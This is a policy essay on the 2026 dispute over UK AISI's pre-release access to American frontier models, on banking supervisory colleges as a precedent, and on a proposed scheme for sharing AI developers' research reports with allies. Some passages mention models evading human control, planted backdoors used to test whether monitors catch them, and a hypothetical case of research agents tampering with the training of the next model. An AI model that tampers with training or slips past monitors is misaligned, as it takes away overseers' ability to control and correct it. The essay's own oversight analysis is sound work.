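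The order does not mention foreign governments, so it neither makes UK AISI a trusted partner nor excludes it. The agencies could have settled this in the framework, which was due by 1 August. But when an administration official later defended keeping models from Britain, the official was quoted citing a general policy towards American companies rather than a term of the framework, so it is unclear whether the framework has any rule for allies.

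Developers also seem to have lost some of their freedom to choose partners. In July the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration now decided which organisations got early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases. Both accounts could be true, since officials can influence who gets a model early without approving its public release. The choice of early users matters more to an ally than the approval of public releases.

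The order is about models, but its reviews could also produce development reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and what their own testers found. The answers would also interest UK AISI. But the order provides for appropriate protection of companies' confidentiality and intellectual property, and for limits on use and disclosure. If those terms allow only American agencies to read the answers, the reviews will give the US government more information but make that information harder to share with allies.

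The Congressional Research Service also notes that a developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and that a government that collects sensitive details about many models in one place creates an attractive target for spies.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. UK AISI, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, did not get access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

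In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This suggests that Anthropic was not deciding alone, though it doesn't prove that the government had told it to leave Britain out.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The date of the request is not public, so it may have come before or after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

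The main reason given was that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A senior official gave Politico a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

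If so, the policy had not always shut Britain out. The British government pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. This could have happened under the policy if American agencies had finished testing the model first and OpenAI then had time to share it. An "America first" rule may leave an ally enough time to test, or none, depending on how long the American review takes.

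The British government was careful in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic", but that no country could deal with these risks alone. In private, the Financial Times reported, officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1.

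Outside government, people disagreed about what had gone wrong. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected the same thing to happen again and called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring this might help with companies that sell in Britain, but it would be hard for them to obey if Washington had told them to do the opposite.

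The dispute ended, at least for the moment, on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and that it covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

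The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

Neither account of the reversal mentions any conditions, but there may still have been some. "Before release" would still be accurate if American agencies took their 30 days first and UK AISI got whatever time was left. Neither account names a model that UK AISI has tested before release since the reversal. Nor do Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who on 17 November described access as restored but warned that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The public evidence therefore shows that developers have permission to share, but not how much they have shared.

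### Orders and requests

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models with Britain, while Reuters and Stan describe a request. The difference matters to a company's lawyers. "Request" seems right, because none of the three mentions a legal instrument.

| Government action in 2026 | Form | Could the developer lawfully refuse? | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|
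| 12 June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding licence requirement | No, unless a court cancelled it | Cut off every foreign user |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Yes | No stated place for allies |
| June request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at first | Request | Yes | Early access only for a small group known to the government |
| September request about UK AISI | Request | Yes | British tests wait for American ones |

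A company can face criminal penalties for exporting without a required licence, but not for turning down a request. It still has to consider what officials might do next. After June, every developer knew that Commerce could shut down a commercial product in an evening. Anthropic had another reason to agree, because it had promised to work with the government on future releases and Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls. Officials could have treated a refusal in September as breaking that promise.

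OpenAI had not received such a letter, yet it had already limited GPT-5.6 when asked, which it called a short-term step. Spencer Fane argues that directives like the June letter make the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That seems right for a direct request from the White House. It is less clear that a developer would feel bound by a preference nobody had told it about, such as a general dislike of sending reports abroad.

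Requests have some advantages for an ally, because officials can withdraw them quickly, as they did in October, without a formal procedure or embarrassment. But the request also gave Britain less to challenge. An "is informed" letter at least cites a statute, and Bloomberg obtained the June letter within four days. A request for silence about a written report might never become public, since Calder could tell UK AISI that the report was not ready.

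### The case for an American review first

The argument for letting the US government go first is strongest for models that are very good at finding software flaws. Each additional tester could leak a newly discovered flaw. If American agencies examine the model first, they can start repairing their own systems while few people know what it can do. They can also press the company to fix the model, which a foreign institute cannot. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

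The argument for testing in America first has some merit, but it only partly explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1. American organisations outside the government already had the model while UK AISI was waiting. Many of the systems at risk also run the same software in both countries, so a British tester who found and reported a flaw could help protect an American hospital too.

The risk of leaks also supports both sides of the argument. UK AISI's tests in July, in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations, give Washington a reason to ask how the institute will contain the next model. But keeping British testers out does little to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Testers who use a model remotely do not receive its weights, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing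 their models.

The harm to allies depends on how long the delay is. If UK AISI gets a model two weeks before the public does, it can still warn banks and government departments about the worst dangers. If it gets the model on release day, attackers have access as soon as British defenders do. A delay also means fewer people are looking for problems while the developer can still fix them easily. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The NSA's expertise may make up for much of the lost capacity in hacking tests, but it is less likely to do so in studies of whether a model deceives its testers or evades human control.

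A short American head start seems reasonable for a model with dangerous new hacking abilities, if allies still get the model well before release. An open-ended wait is much harder to defend, because it leaves allies unprepared and adds little to American security once the urgent repairs are done.

There is less reason to delay a written report. UK AISI can't attack anything by reading Calder's fifteen pages, and American agencies would not usually need to repair their systems first. A delay of days or weeks may make sense if the report describes an unrepaired flaw. The report could also leak, but holding it for 30 days would not reduce that risk. Washington would do better to spend the time deciding who in London may read it and whether they need the annex.

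## Banking supervisory colleges

Bank supervisors have spent about fifty years working out which foreign officials may read confidential information about a private company. They do this mainly through supervisory colleges. Each college is a standing group of the national supervisors of one international bank, led by the supervisor from the bank's home country. Members exchange risk assessments, business plans and audit findings, so colleges are a closer precedent for sharing Calder's report than the recent disputes over access to models.

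### A bank that no supervisor sees whole

Suppose a Canadian bank has a subsidiary in London and a branch in Singapore. The subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital and a British licence. The branch is legally part of the Canadian bank, so it fails if the bank does. British and Singaporean officials, the host supervisors, can inspect the business in their own countries but can't easily tell whether the parent bank is sound. The Canadian home supervisor oversees the whole group but relies partly on the hosts for information about its foreign offices. A dishonest bank can move its bad loans to the office where supervisors are least likely to find them.

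In 1975, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued its first guidance on how countries should divide the supervision of international banks. Central bankers had set up the committee after a German bank, Herstatt, failed in 1974 and left banks in other countries unpaid. The guidance, known as the Concordat, worked best for a bank with a strong home supervisor, which the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did not really have.

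The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's officials were formally responsible for a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere. Until 1987, BCCI divided its audit between two firms. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI, one of the first such colleges. They exchanged information, but no member had a full view of the group, and the bank's managers kept hiding huge losses. Regulators in several countries closed the bank on 5 July 1991.

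The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Every international bank should have a home supervisor that can supervise the whole group and has the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. Both home and host supervisors should agree before a bank opens an office abroad. If a host finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank or keep it out, which gives hosts a way to penalise a bank for poor supervision at home.

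Many supervisors had only recently turned their contacts into formal colleges when the 2008 financial crisis began, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). That November, the G20 leaders called for a college for every major cross-border financial institution. The committee published good practice principles in 2010 and revised them in 2014, partly to make them more realistic. Under the 2014 version, colleges generally do not make decisions or replace national supervision.

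The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) lists 65 banks for which supervisors in 20 countries had colleges by June 2017. Seven of the banks were American, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup but not Wells Fargo, which had no college because it did most of its business at home. US officials therefore have long experience of briefing other governments on the inner workings of American companies.

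### A college's working year

The Canadian supervisor begins by choosing the college's members. It considers how much of the group's business and risk is in each country, and how important the bank is there, because a branch that is tiny for the bank may hold a large share of a small country's deposits. Host-country supervisors that are left out can ask why, but the Canadian supervisor makes the final decision.

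Large banks often have a core college for the most important hosts and a "universal" college for most of the others. In the case studies the Basel Committee collected, core colleges had three to ten members, who received the most detailed information. The committee had warned in 2014 that members may share less as a college grows.

Members also need written terms. They usually sign non-binding memoranda of understanding in pairs, and sometimes add a confidentiality agreement for a particular college. Under the Basel Committee's model terms, a supervisor may use confidential information it receives only for lawful supervisory purposes. Originator control also applies, so the recipient needs consent from the supervisor that supplied the information, not from the bank, before passing it on. If the law compels the recipient to disclose the information, it promptly warns the supervisor that supplied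 it.

Core colleges for the largest banks should hold a main meeting at least once a year. Beforehand, the hosts raise their concerns and the home supervisor circulates an agenda and papers. The members then assess the bank's risks together. Typically, the home supervisor presents its view of the group, each host presents its view of the local business, and they adjust their assessments where necessary. For instance, the British supervisor might report that traders in London routinely exceed limits that the head office believes they respect.

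The meeting takes a day or two. The bank's executives often attend part of it to present their strategy and answer questions. Members may see stress test results, strategic plans, highlights of internal audits and the home supervisor's criticisms of how the bank manages risk. Calder's fifteen pages on how its research works would fit among these papers. Many home supervisors put the documents on a secure website instead of emailing them.

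After a meeting, the home supervisor circulates the main conclusions, and some members may inspect part of the bank together. The committee wants members to tell each other about serious problems as soon as practical rather than wait for the next meeting. At least one home supervisor sends the host supervisors a quarterly newsletter.

Members of EU colleges have more to do because they make joint decisions on how much capital and liquidity a banking group needs. EU law requires home supervisors to set up these colleges, as A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS for supervisory colleges* (2025) explains. The current versions of the detailed rules came into force on 28 August 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

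For the largest banks, officials plan for failure in a separate crisis management group, which also includes central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that wind up failing banks. The college is meant to deal with a working bank and the crisis group with a failing one, but the Basel Committee acknowledges that it is not always clear when the crisis group should take over. Host supervisors outside the crisis group most need to know what is going on during this transition.

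### The legal gateways and the bank's consent

The U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors* (12 U.S.C. 3109) lets the Federal Reserve and other federal banking agencies give foreign bank supervisors information they obtained through their own supervisory work. Congress added this power in December 1991, five months after regulators closed BCCI. Before disclosing anything, the agency must decide that disclosure is appropriate and will not prejudice US interests. Where necessary, it must also get the foreign supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as the law allows.

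The gateway applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so an official who uses it properly does not risk violating the Trade Secrets Act. The recipient must be a bank regulator or supervisor, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's rule, *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors* (eCFR), requires that disclosure be appropriate for bank supervision or regulation. The gateway permits disclosure but does not require it, so a British supervisor has no right to any particular document.

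In 2006 Congress added protection for information that foreign supervisors give to American banking agencies. If a foreign supervisor supplies information under a suitable arrangement and states in writing that publication would break its own law, the American agency generally cannot be compelled to disclose it. Congressional committees can still obtain it, and so can a court in a case that the US government brings.

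A supervisor from outside the EU can join an EU-led college only if the EU members agree that its confidentiality rules are equivalent to their own. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, helps them decide by publishing assessments of foreign regimes, as described in its *Recommendation on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes*. With these assessments, members don't have to study Australian or Brazilian secrecy law each time a bank expands.

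The European Banking Authority assessed the confidentiality regime of New York's Department of Financial Services in its *Amended Guidelines on equivalence of confidentiality regimes* (2020). The same department will house the state's new AI office. An assessment of how it protects banking secrets would not automatically cover reports from AI developers, but it would give European officials a starting point.

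The equivalence test can also exclude useful participants. The EU has separate colleges for supervising how financial firms prevent money laundering. By May 2025, 57 of these 258 colleges had admitted at least one observer from outside the EU, up from 41 at the end of 2023. The EBA's *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025) partly attributes the low number to missing equivalence assessments.

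Neither the American gateway nor the EU test requires the bank's consent, though the Basel Committee expects the home supervisor to tell the bank which authorities belong to its college. A bank that objects to one of them can complain, but unlike Calder, whose report is voluntary, it must give its accounts to its home supervisor to stay in business.

### What reviews of colleges have found

Supervisors surveyed for the Basel Committee's 2017 review reported clear progress in sharing information since 2015 and thought the amount they received was generally appropriate. Home supervisors were more likely than host supervisors to agree strongly rather than just agree. The gap was wider on preparing for crises. Most hosts believed they had useful information about this, but most also described their own contribution to the discussion as limited or non-existent.

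Supervisors also mentioned legal obstacles, "real or perceived". Some hesitated to answer requests that gave no clear reason or had no effective legal framework behind them. A legal gateway is evidently not enough if officials are unsure how to use it. Home supervisors also complained that organising a college takes a lot of staff time.

These are supervisors' opinions of their own work, so they are probably generous. The EBA attends some colleges and can judge for itself. In 2025 its staff followed six closely and went to nine meetings. They rated cooperation as good overall, and members discussed early warning signs such as falling asset quality. However, the EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) reports that the home supervisor sometimes drove most of the sharing, and that in some cases papers arrived only shortly before the meeting. Members still tended to discuss the bank one local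 business at a time, although the point of a college is to look at the whole group.

Colleges seem to be much better at spreading information than at getting anyone to act on it. Only 19% of the anti-money-laundering colleges told the EBA that they had agreed on a common approach or joint action, and just two had carried out joint inspections. In one college, the members found a shared problem and agreed on a response, but it didn't work. They never considered anything tougher, and the problem remained.

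### Measuring the effect on banks

*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022) tested whether cooperation between supervisors makes banks safer, using agreements signed by 93 countries. The working-paper version followed 197 international banks from 1995 to 2013 and calculated how much of each bank's foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home supervisor.

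They measured a bank's safety mainly by its Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall before losses wiped out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. A bank that earns 1% on its assets, with equity worth 9% of them and a standard deviation of half a percentage point in its return, has a Z-score of 20.

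The economists compared each bank with its own average over time and allowed for its size, its lending quality and conditions in its home country. When the covered share of a bank's foreign business rose by one standard deviation, or about 45 percentage points, its Z-score rose by 24%, enough to take a bank from 20 to almost 25. The gain came from steadier profits rather than more capital. This makes sense because regulators already set capital standards, while risky lending abroad is harder to see from a distance.

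The improvement was 53% among the smaller half of the banks, but the economists found no significant benefit among the larger half. They suspect that the biggest banks are too complex for this kind of cooperation to help much. Cooperation was also more than twice as effective where banks had to have a licensed or certified outside auditor check their accounts.

Safer banks might have attracted more cooperation, rather than cooperation making banks safer. To account for this possibility, the economists used how similarly countries voted in the UN General Assembly to predict which would cooperate, since a single bank is unlikely to affect those votes. Cooperation was still associated with safer banks, though the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The economists do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

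The study also provides limited evidence about colleges because its main measure counts any agreement, from a simple memorandum to a shared supervisor. Of the 441 pairs of countries whose type of agreement was known in 2013, about half had a college. The data show that an agreement existed but not whether either side sent the other a candid document.

Later work suggests another reason why the largest banks did not become safer. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) examines 268 agreements and finds that banks moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries the agreements did not cover. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. An earlier version, *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2022), covers 113 banking groups with 663 subsidiaries. On average, an agreement covered only 41% of the countries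 where the affected groups had subsidiaries, so the groups could move business to the others.

For frontier AI, the lack of a measured benefit at large banks is the most discouraging result, because the leading developers are also large, complicated companies. The finding on auditors is more encouraging, since an ally can do more with a report that somebody independent has checked, and several American developers have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The finding on shifting risk applies less well to AI. Calder would have little reason to move its research abroad merely because Britain had read about it, though it might if Britain and the United States also began to restrict the research.

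### When home authorities keep bad news to themselves

A home supervisor can have a good reason not to tell host supervisors that a bank is weak. Once they know, each may order the bank's local business to keep its cash in the country, which can cause the parent bank to fail. The home supervisor may believe that withholding the news for a few more weeks will save the bank.

Iceland in 2008 is the clearest case. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took internet savings in Britain through a branch under the name Icesave, so Iceland was mainly responsible for the bank's soundness. Iceland's parliamentary inquiry later established that the central bank's governors had privately warned ministers in February that the banks were in grave danger. In May the central bank published a report describing the financial system as broadly sound, and that month Landsbanki opened Icesave to Dutch savers. The bank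 failed in October, when more than 400,000 British and Dutch savers had money in it. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze its assets.

The other well-known failures match the pattern less closely. Lehman Brothers' London business sent its spare cash to New York each evening and relied on getting it back. On 15 September 2008 the money did not arrive, and the London company collapsed. British officials had taken part in rescue talks that weekend, so they knew the group was in danger, but they had no control over the cash.

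Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, failed two weeks later even though the two countries' supervisors had worked together for years. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed on a joint rescue on 28 September, but within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch businesses. Although the supervisors shared plenty of information, each government had its own taxpayers to protect.

Credit Suisse is a more recent test of the arrangements that supervisors built after 2008. Swiss officials spent months preparing for its possible failure with their main American and British counterparts. On 19 March 2023, the Swiss government announced a takeover by UBS instead of using the resolution plan that foreign authorities had helped to prepare. In its review that October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, called for better communication with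 authorities outside the core crisis group. There is no clear public evidence that the Swiss hid the bank's condition from their closest partners, but officials outside the core group had more reason to complain.

An ally that learned about Calder's automated research could not start a run on the company, but it might restrict Calder's models, warn the public or put more money into a competitor. American officials could see any of these as a reason to withhold the information. A college would make withholding it more awkward, since the officials would have to face the same colleagues at the next meeting, but they could still be tempted.

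### How far the comparison holds for AI

Host bank supervisors get information partly because they can cause problems for a bank that doesn't provide it. The table compares their position with that of Britain and the EU when dealing with an American AI developer.

| What a host bank supervisor has | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse or restrict the local business | No specific power over frontier models | Partly; the Commission can restrict models on the EU market under the AI Act |
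| Right to demand information from the company | No; UK AISI relies on consent | Yes, for models that the Act covers |
| Information that the home government wants | Some, from UK AISI's own tests | Less, as its access to models is recent |
| Common measures of risk | Some shared test methods | The same |
| Secrecy rules that foreign officials know well | General law, with no AI equivalent of the banking assessments | Article 78 of the AI Act, still new |
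| A gateway in the home country's law | None specific to AI reports | None specific to AI reports |

Britain's position is weak partly by choice. Parliament could require developers to provide information as a condition of selling their models in Britain. Some developers also have staff there, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could reach people and records as well as products. But a bank's host country supervises a licensed business with its own managers and books, whereas Calder might serve all its British customers from servers in Oregon and have nobody in London who knows how its research works.

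Hosts have used their power to change supervision in the home country. In the early 2000s the EU prepared to impose extra requirements on American investment banks unless somebody supervised each group as a whole. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission created a voluntary programme to do this, which Lehman and others joined. The programme did not stop Lehman from failing, and the commission's chairman closed it eleven days after the collapse, saying voluntary regulation did not work. An ally with a large market can therefore push the US government to collect information, but the resulting scheme may be weak.

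Bank supervisors also agree fairly well on what they are measuring. A capital ratio compares a bank's own funds with its assets, weighted by risk. Banks can make their ratios look better than they should, and supervisors argue about the weights, but an official in Singapore knows roughly what a Canadian ratio means. Nobody has an equivalent measure for automated AI research. If Calder reports that models do 80% of the work, it might be counting experiments, lines of code or hours of human labour saved, and each could give a very different percentage.

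The most basic gap is in the home country, where CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements but is not a supervisor with a right to inspect Calder. As BCCI showed, a college can only pool what its members know. If Calder has told CAISI nothing about automated research, having CAISI chair a college of allied governments will not help. Any of the three bills now before Congress could change this by creating a regulator.

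AI also differs from banking in ways that more legal powers would not fix. A bank's plans could help a competitor or move its share price, but they would rarely help a hostile state. Calder's training method might help one, which is a good reason to share less of it than bank supervisors share with each other. The banking rule for choosing members would miss some countries at risk, because an escaped AI agent can do harm where Calder has no customers. An annual meeting would be far too slow, given that Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview within five months.

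The best-known published proposal to borrow from financial regulation came in 2023, when the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested a "geotechnology stability board". National authorities would use the board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to watch for dangers from AI and coordinate their responses. It would deal with AI as a whole, whereas a supervisory college deals with one company and can start much smaller. The Basel Committee accepts that a core college may consist of only two supervisors.

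## How an arrangement for sharing AI research reports could work

An arrangement for AI could start just as small, with CAISI, UK AISI and one willing developer. Researchers have already proposed many of its parts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But most of these proposals are about what companies should tell their own government or each other, and few address how reports would be shared with other governments.

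The arrangement below combines some of them with rules from banking, drug regulation and intelligence. No government has tried this combination, and the deadlines are guesses about what officials could manage.

| Step | Where the idea comes from | What the combination adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort the report by tier | Thurnherr's tiers | Each part of a report gets its own tier |
| 2. Choose recipients for each tier | Core and wider colleges in banking | Different versions for an institute, an intelligence partner and the network |
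| 3. Apply a consent rule | Drug regulation and merger reviews | A different rule for each part |
| 4. Use a legal gateway | US banking law | An equivalent for AI reports, which Congress would have to write |
| 5. Send a summary or allow supervised reading | The FDA's visiting scientists; METR's reviews of Anthropic | The ally's readers may question the developer's staff |
| 6. Restrict use and onward sharing | Frontier Model Forum agreement; originator control | An expiry date for every copy |
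| 7. Log access | Normal practice for secret documents | The developer sees part of the log |
| 8. Allow emergency sharing | Nuclear incident reporting | Permission lapses after 72 hours |

### What Calder's claim means

Before CAISI can sort Calder's report, both governments need to know what "AI does most of our research" means. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results.

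Depending on the level chosen, Anthropic could truthfully have said that AI did most of its research or about a quarter of it. By the company's own figures for August 2026, AI worked at level 3 or above in more than 90% of its AI research and development, but led the work (level 4) in only 26%, up from under 1% in February.

Suppose Calder reports that its models lead 60% of research tasks. Pistillo and colleagues would also want a breakdown by type of task, because an average can hide a line of research in which AI does every step. They would ask which decisions Calder reserves for people and how much computing power its AI agents can use without permission. They also suggest testing human oversight by having the company plant flaws, such as a back door in some code, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence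 explosion?* (2026) adds measures of the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

An ally also needs the report early. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The deadlines should therefore run from the day CAISI receives Calder's report, regardless of Calder's plans for a public release.

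### From sorting to supervised reading

CAISI would take a week to sort the report. The annex on the training method and the fifteen pages would go in the top tier, and the one-sentence finding would go in the middle tier. CAISI and Calder would then write a two-page summary that is less sensitive than the full text. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing raw figures with normalised ones. For example, Calder could say that its research agents use three times as much computing power as in January, without saying how many chips it has.

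Choosing recipients separately for each report would be slow. IAPS, in a response to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules, suggested that officials tag groups of reports for particular recipients over a set period. For example, CAISI could tag all reports on automated research for UK AISI for a year, then review the list. IAPS also suggested that the agency could act as a clearing house, sorting reports by urgency before passing them on. This would help with a problem the Frontier Model Forum describes, where vague sharing schemes send some people too much trivial information while the people who most need a report never get it because nobody named them as recipients.

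Calder would consent by signing a one-year waiver that lets CAISI share the summary and the fifteen pages with named British recipients. The annex would need separate permission. If CAISI wanted to share something outside the waiver, it would give Calder ten working days to object and then decide. It could share without consent only in an emergency.

American law does not yet clearly allow CAISI to overrule an objection or to share reports without the developer's consent. Congress would have to create a legal gateway for sharing reports, like the one for bank supervisors. Until then, the arrangement would work only for developers that sign the waiver, and CAISI would have to treat an objection as final.

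UK AISI would keep a copy of only the summary. Two or three of its analysts would read the fifteen pages under supervision at CAISI's office, without phones, and CAISI would check their notes before they left. This would prevent someone from copying the whole file or stealing it later from a British server. It wouldn't stop an analyst from remembering the main ideas, and the Trade Secrets Act and export controls would still apply.

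Outsiders can go much further, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. British analysts might need only a few days for one report, but they should also be able to interview the people who wrote it.

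UK AISI would then accept limits on how it uses the information. The Frontier Model Forum permits its members to use shared information only for safety and security purposes, including threat detection, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. UK AISI could similarly be allowed to use the information to plan tests, warn ministers and help the NCSC prepare defences, but not to advise on industrial policy or help a British AI company. It would need CAISI's permission to share the information further, and would delete the summary after a year unless CAISI renewed it.

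CAISI and UK AISI would both log who read which document and when. Calder could see how many people had read its report and where they worked, but not their names. A log cannot prevent a leak, but people tend to be more careful if they know an investigator could identify them.

### What each recipient would get

| Recipient | What it gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, the close ally's institute | Two-page summary that names Calder | Within two weeks |
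| | Supervised reading of the fifteen pages | Within a month |
| | Supervised reading of the annex | Only if Calder gives separate permission |
| NCSC, the intelligence partner | One-page classified note on the risks of theft, sabotage and cyberattack | Within two weeks, or the same day if there is a threat |
| The network's other eight members | The scale and questions for measuring automated research | At once |
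| | A finding that combines several developers and names none | After 90 days |

The NCSC would get less information than UK AISI because it has a narrower job. It needs to know that Calder has become a more attractive target for spies, and perhaps that better hacking models may arrive sooner than expected. Its staff don't need to judge whether the 60% figure is right. If they had doubts, they could ask the UK AISI analysts who had read the full text, and CAISI should permit those conversations in advance.

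The rest of the network would wait longest for the finding about automation. Removing Calder's name alone would not hide much, so CAISI could combine the finding with reports from other developers, if it had any, and say that AI now leads most research tasks in at least one top American company. A 90-day delay would make the news less useful to Calder's competitors, but also to the Japanese and Kenyan governments, which is a real drawback of the design.

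### The arithmetic of leaks

Thurnherr notes that a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the information. A simple formula shows how quickly. If each recipient leaks with probability p, each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If the recipients behave independently, all n of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for a document like Calder's, so this example assumes 2% a year. The chance of a leak within the year is then 2% with one recipient, 9.6% with five and 18.3% with ten. One recipient that keeps a copy for five years also has a 9.6% chance of leaking it, which is the reason for the expiry date.

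The same reasoning applies to people inside an institute. If twenty people read a report and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the institute's risk of a leak is about 2%. With ten readers, the risk is about 1%.

However, the recipients' leak risks may not be independent. Suppose all ten download the report from one secure website, which has a 3% chance of a breach. The total risk rises from 18.3% to 20.7%, and a single attack could expose everything on the site. People may also become careless if they know many others have the same document, because investigators would struggle to trace a leak to them. If this doubled p to 4%, the risk with ten recipients would be 33.5%.

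Dependence can also lower the chance of a leak. If the ten institutes had exactly the same weakness, so that either all of them leaked or none did, the chance would be only 2%. The formula is a reasonable starting point for comparing short and long lists of recipients, but officials shouldn't treat its results as precise.

Summaries mainly reduce the harm from a leak, not its probability. Suppose a leak of the full fifteen pages would do 100 units of harm and a leak of a summary would do 5. If ten recipients all had the full text, the expected harm would be about 18 units (an 18.3% chance of a leak times 100). In the arrangement above, only UK AISI reads the full text, while the NCSC and the network's eight other members get summaries. Even if not holding a copy made UK AISI no less likely to leak the full text, the total expected harm would be about 2.8 units, with 2 from UK AISI and 0.8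 from the other nine recipients.

People may well guard a summary less carefully than a secret report. If the nine were twice as likely to leak, the total would still be only about 3.5 units.

The figure of 5 could be too low, though, because a single sentence about Calder could affect competitors in two ways. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results can point competitors towards research they would not have thought promising. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research if they see a company move computing power to internal use.

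### Emergencies

The ordinary steps take weeks. Suppose one night Calder's monitors flag 5,000 actions by its research agents, some of which seem to be tampering with the training of the next model. Pistillo and colleagues use the same number to show how easily human review can fall behind. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records a week, so 5,000 would take them almost two years. A company would presumably work faster in a crisis, but if its review times suddenly grew longer, that would be a good reason to call the government.

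*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at each company and agency, and 24-hour telephone lines. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power, where American plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. Calder would ring CAISI, which would then have six hours to warn UK AISI and the NCSC. The first notice would cover only what happened, what effects Calder had seen and what it had done so far. The Frontier Model Forum rightly warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to give the cause before they know it.

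CAISI's duty officer could send this notice without waiting for Calder's consent or a meeting of senior officials, if Congress had authorised this or Calder had agreed to it in the waiver. The permission would lapse after 72 hours, to discourage officials in a hurry from treating routine information as an emergency. By then CAISI would have to put the information through the ordinary steps or ask the recipients to delete it.

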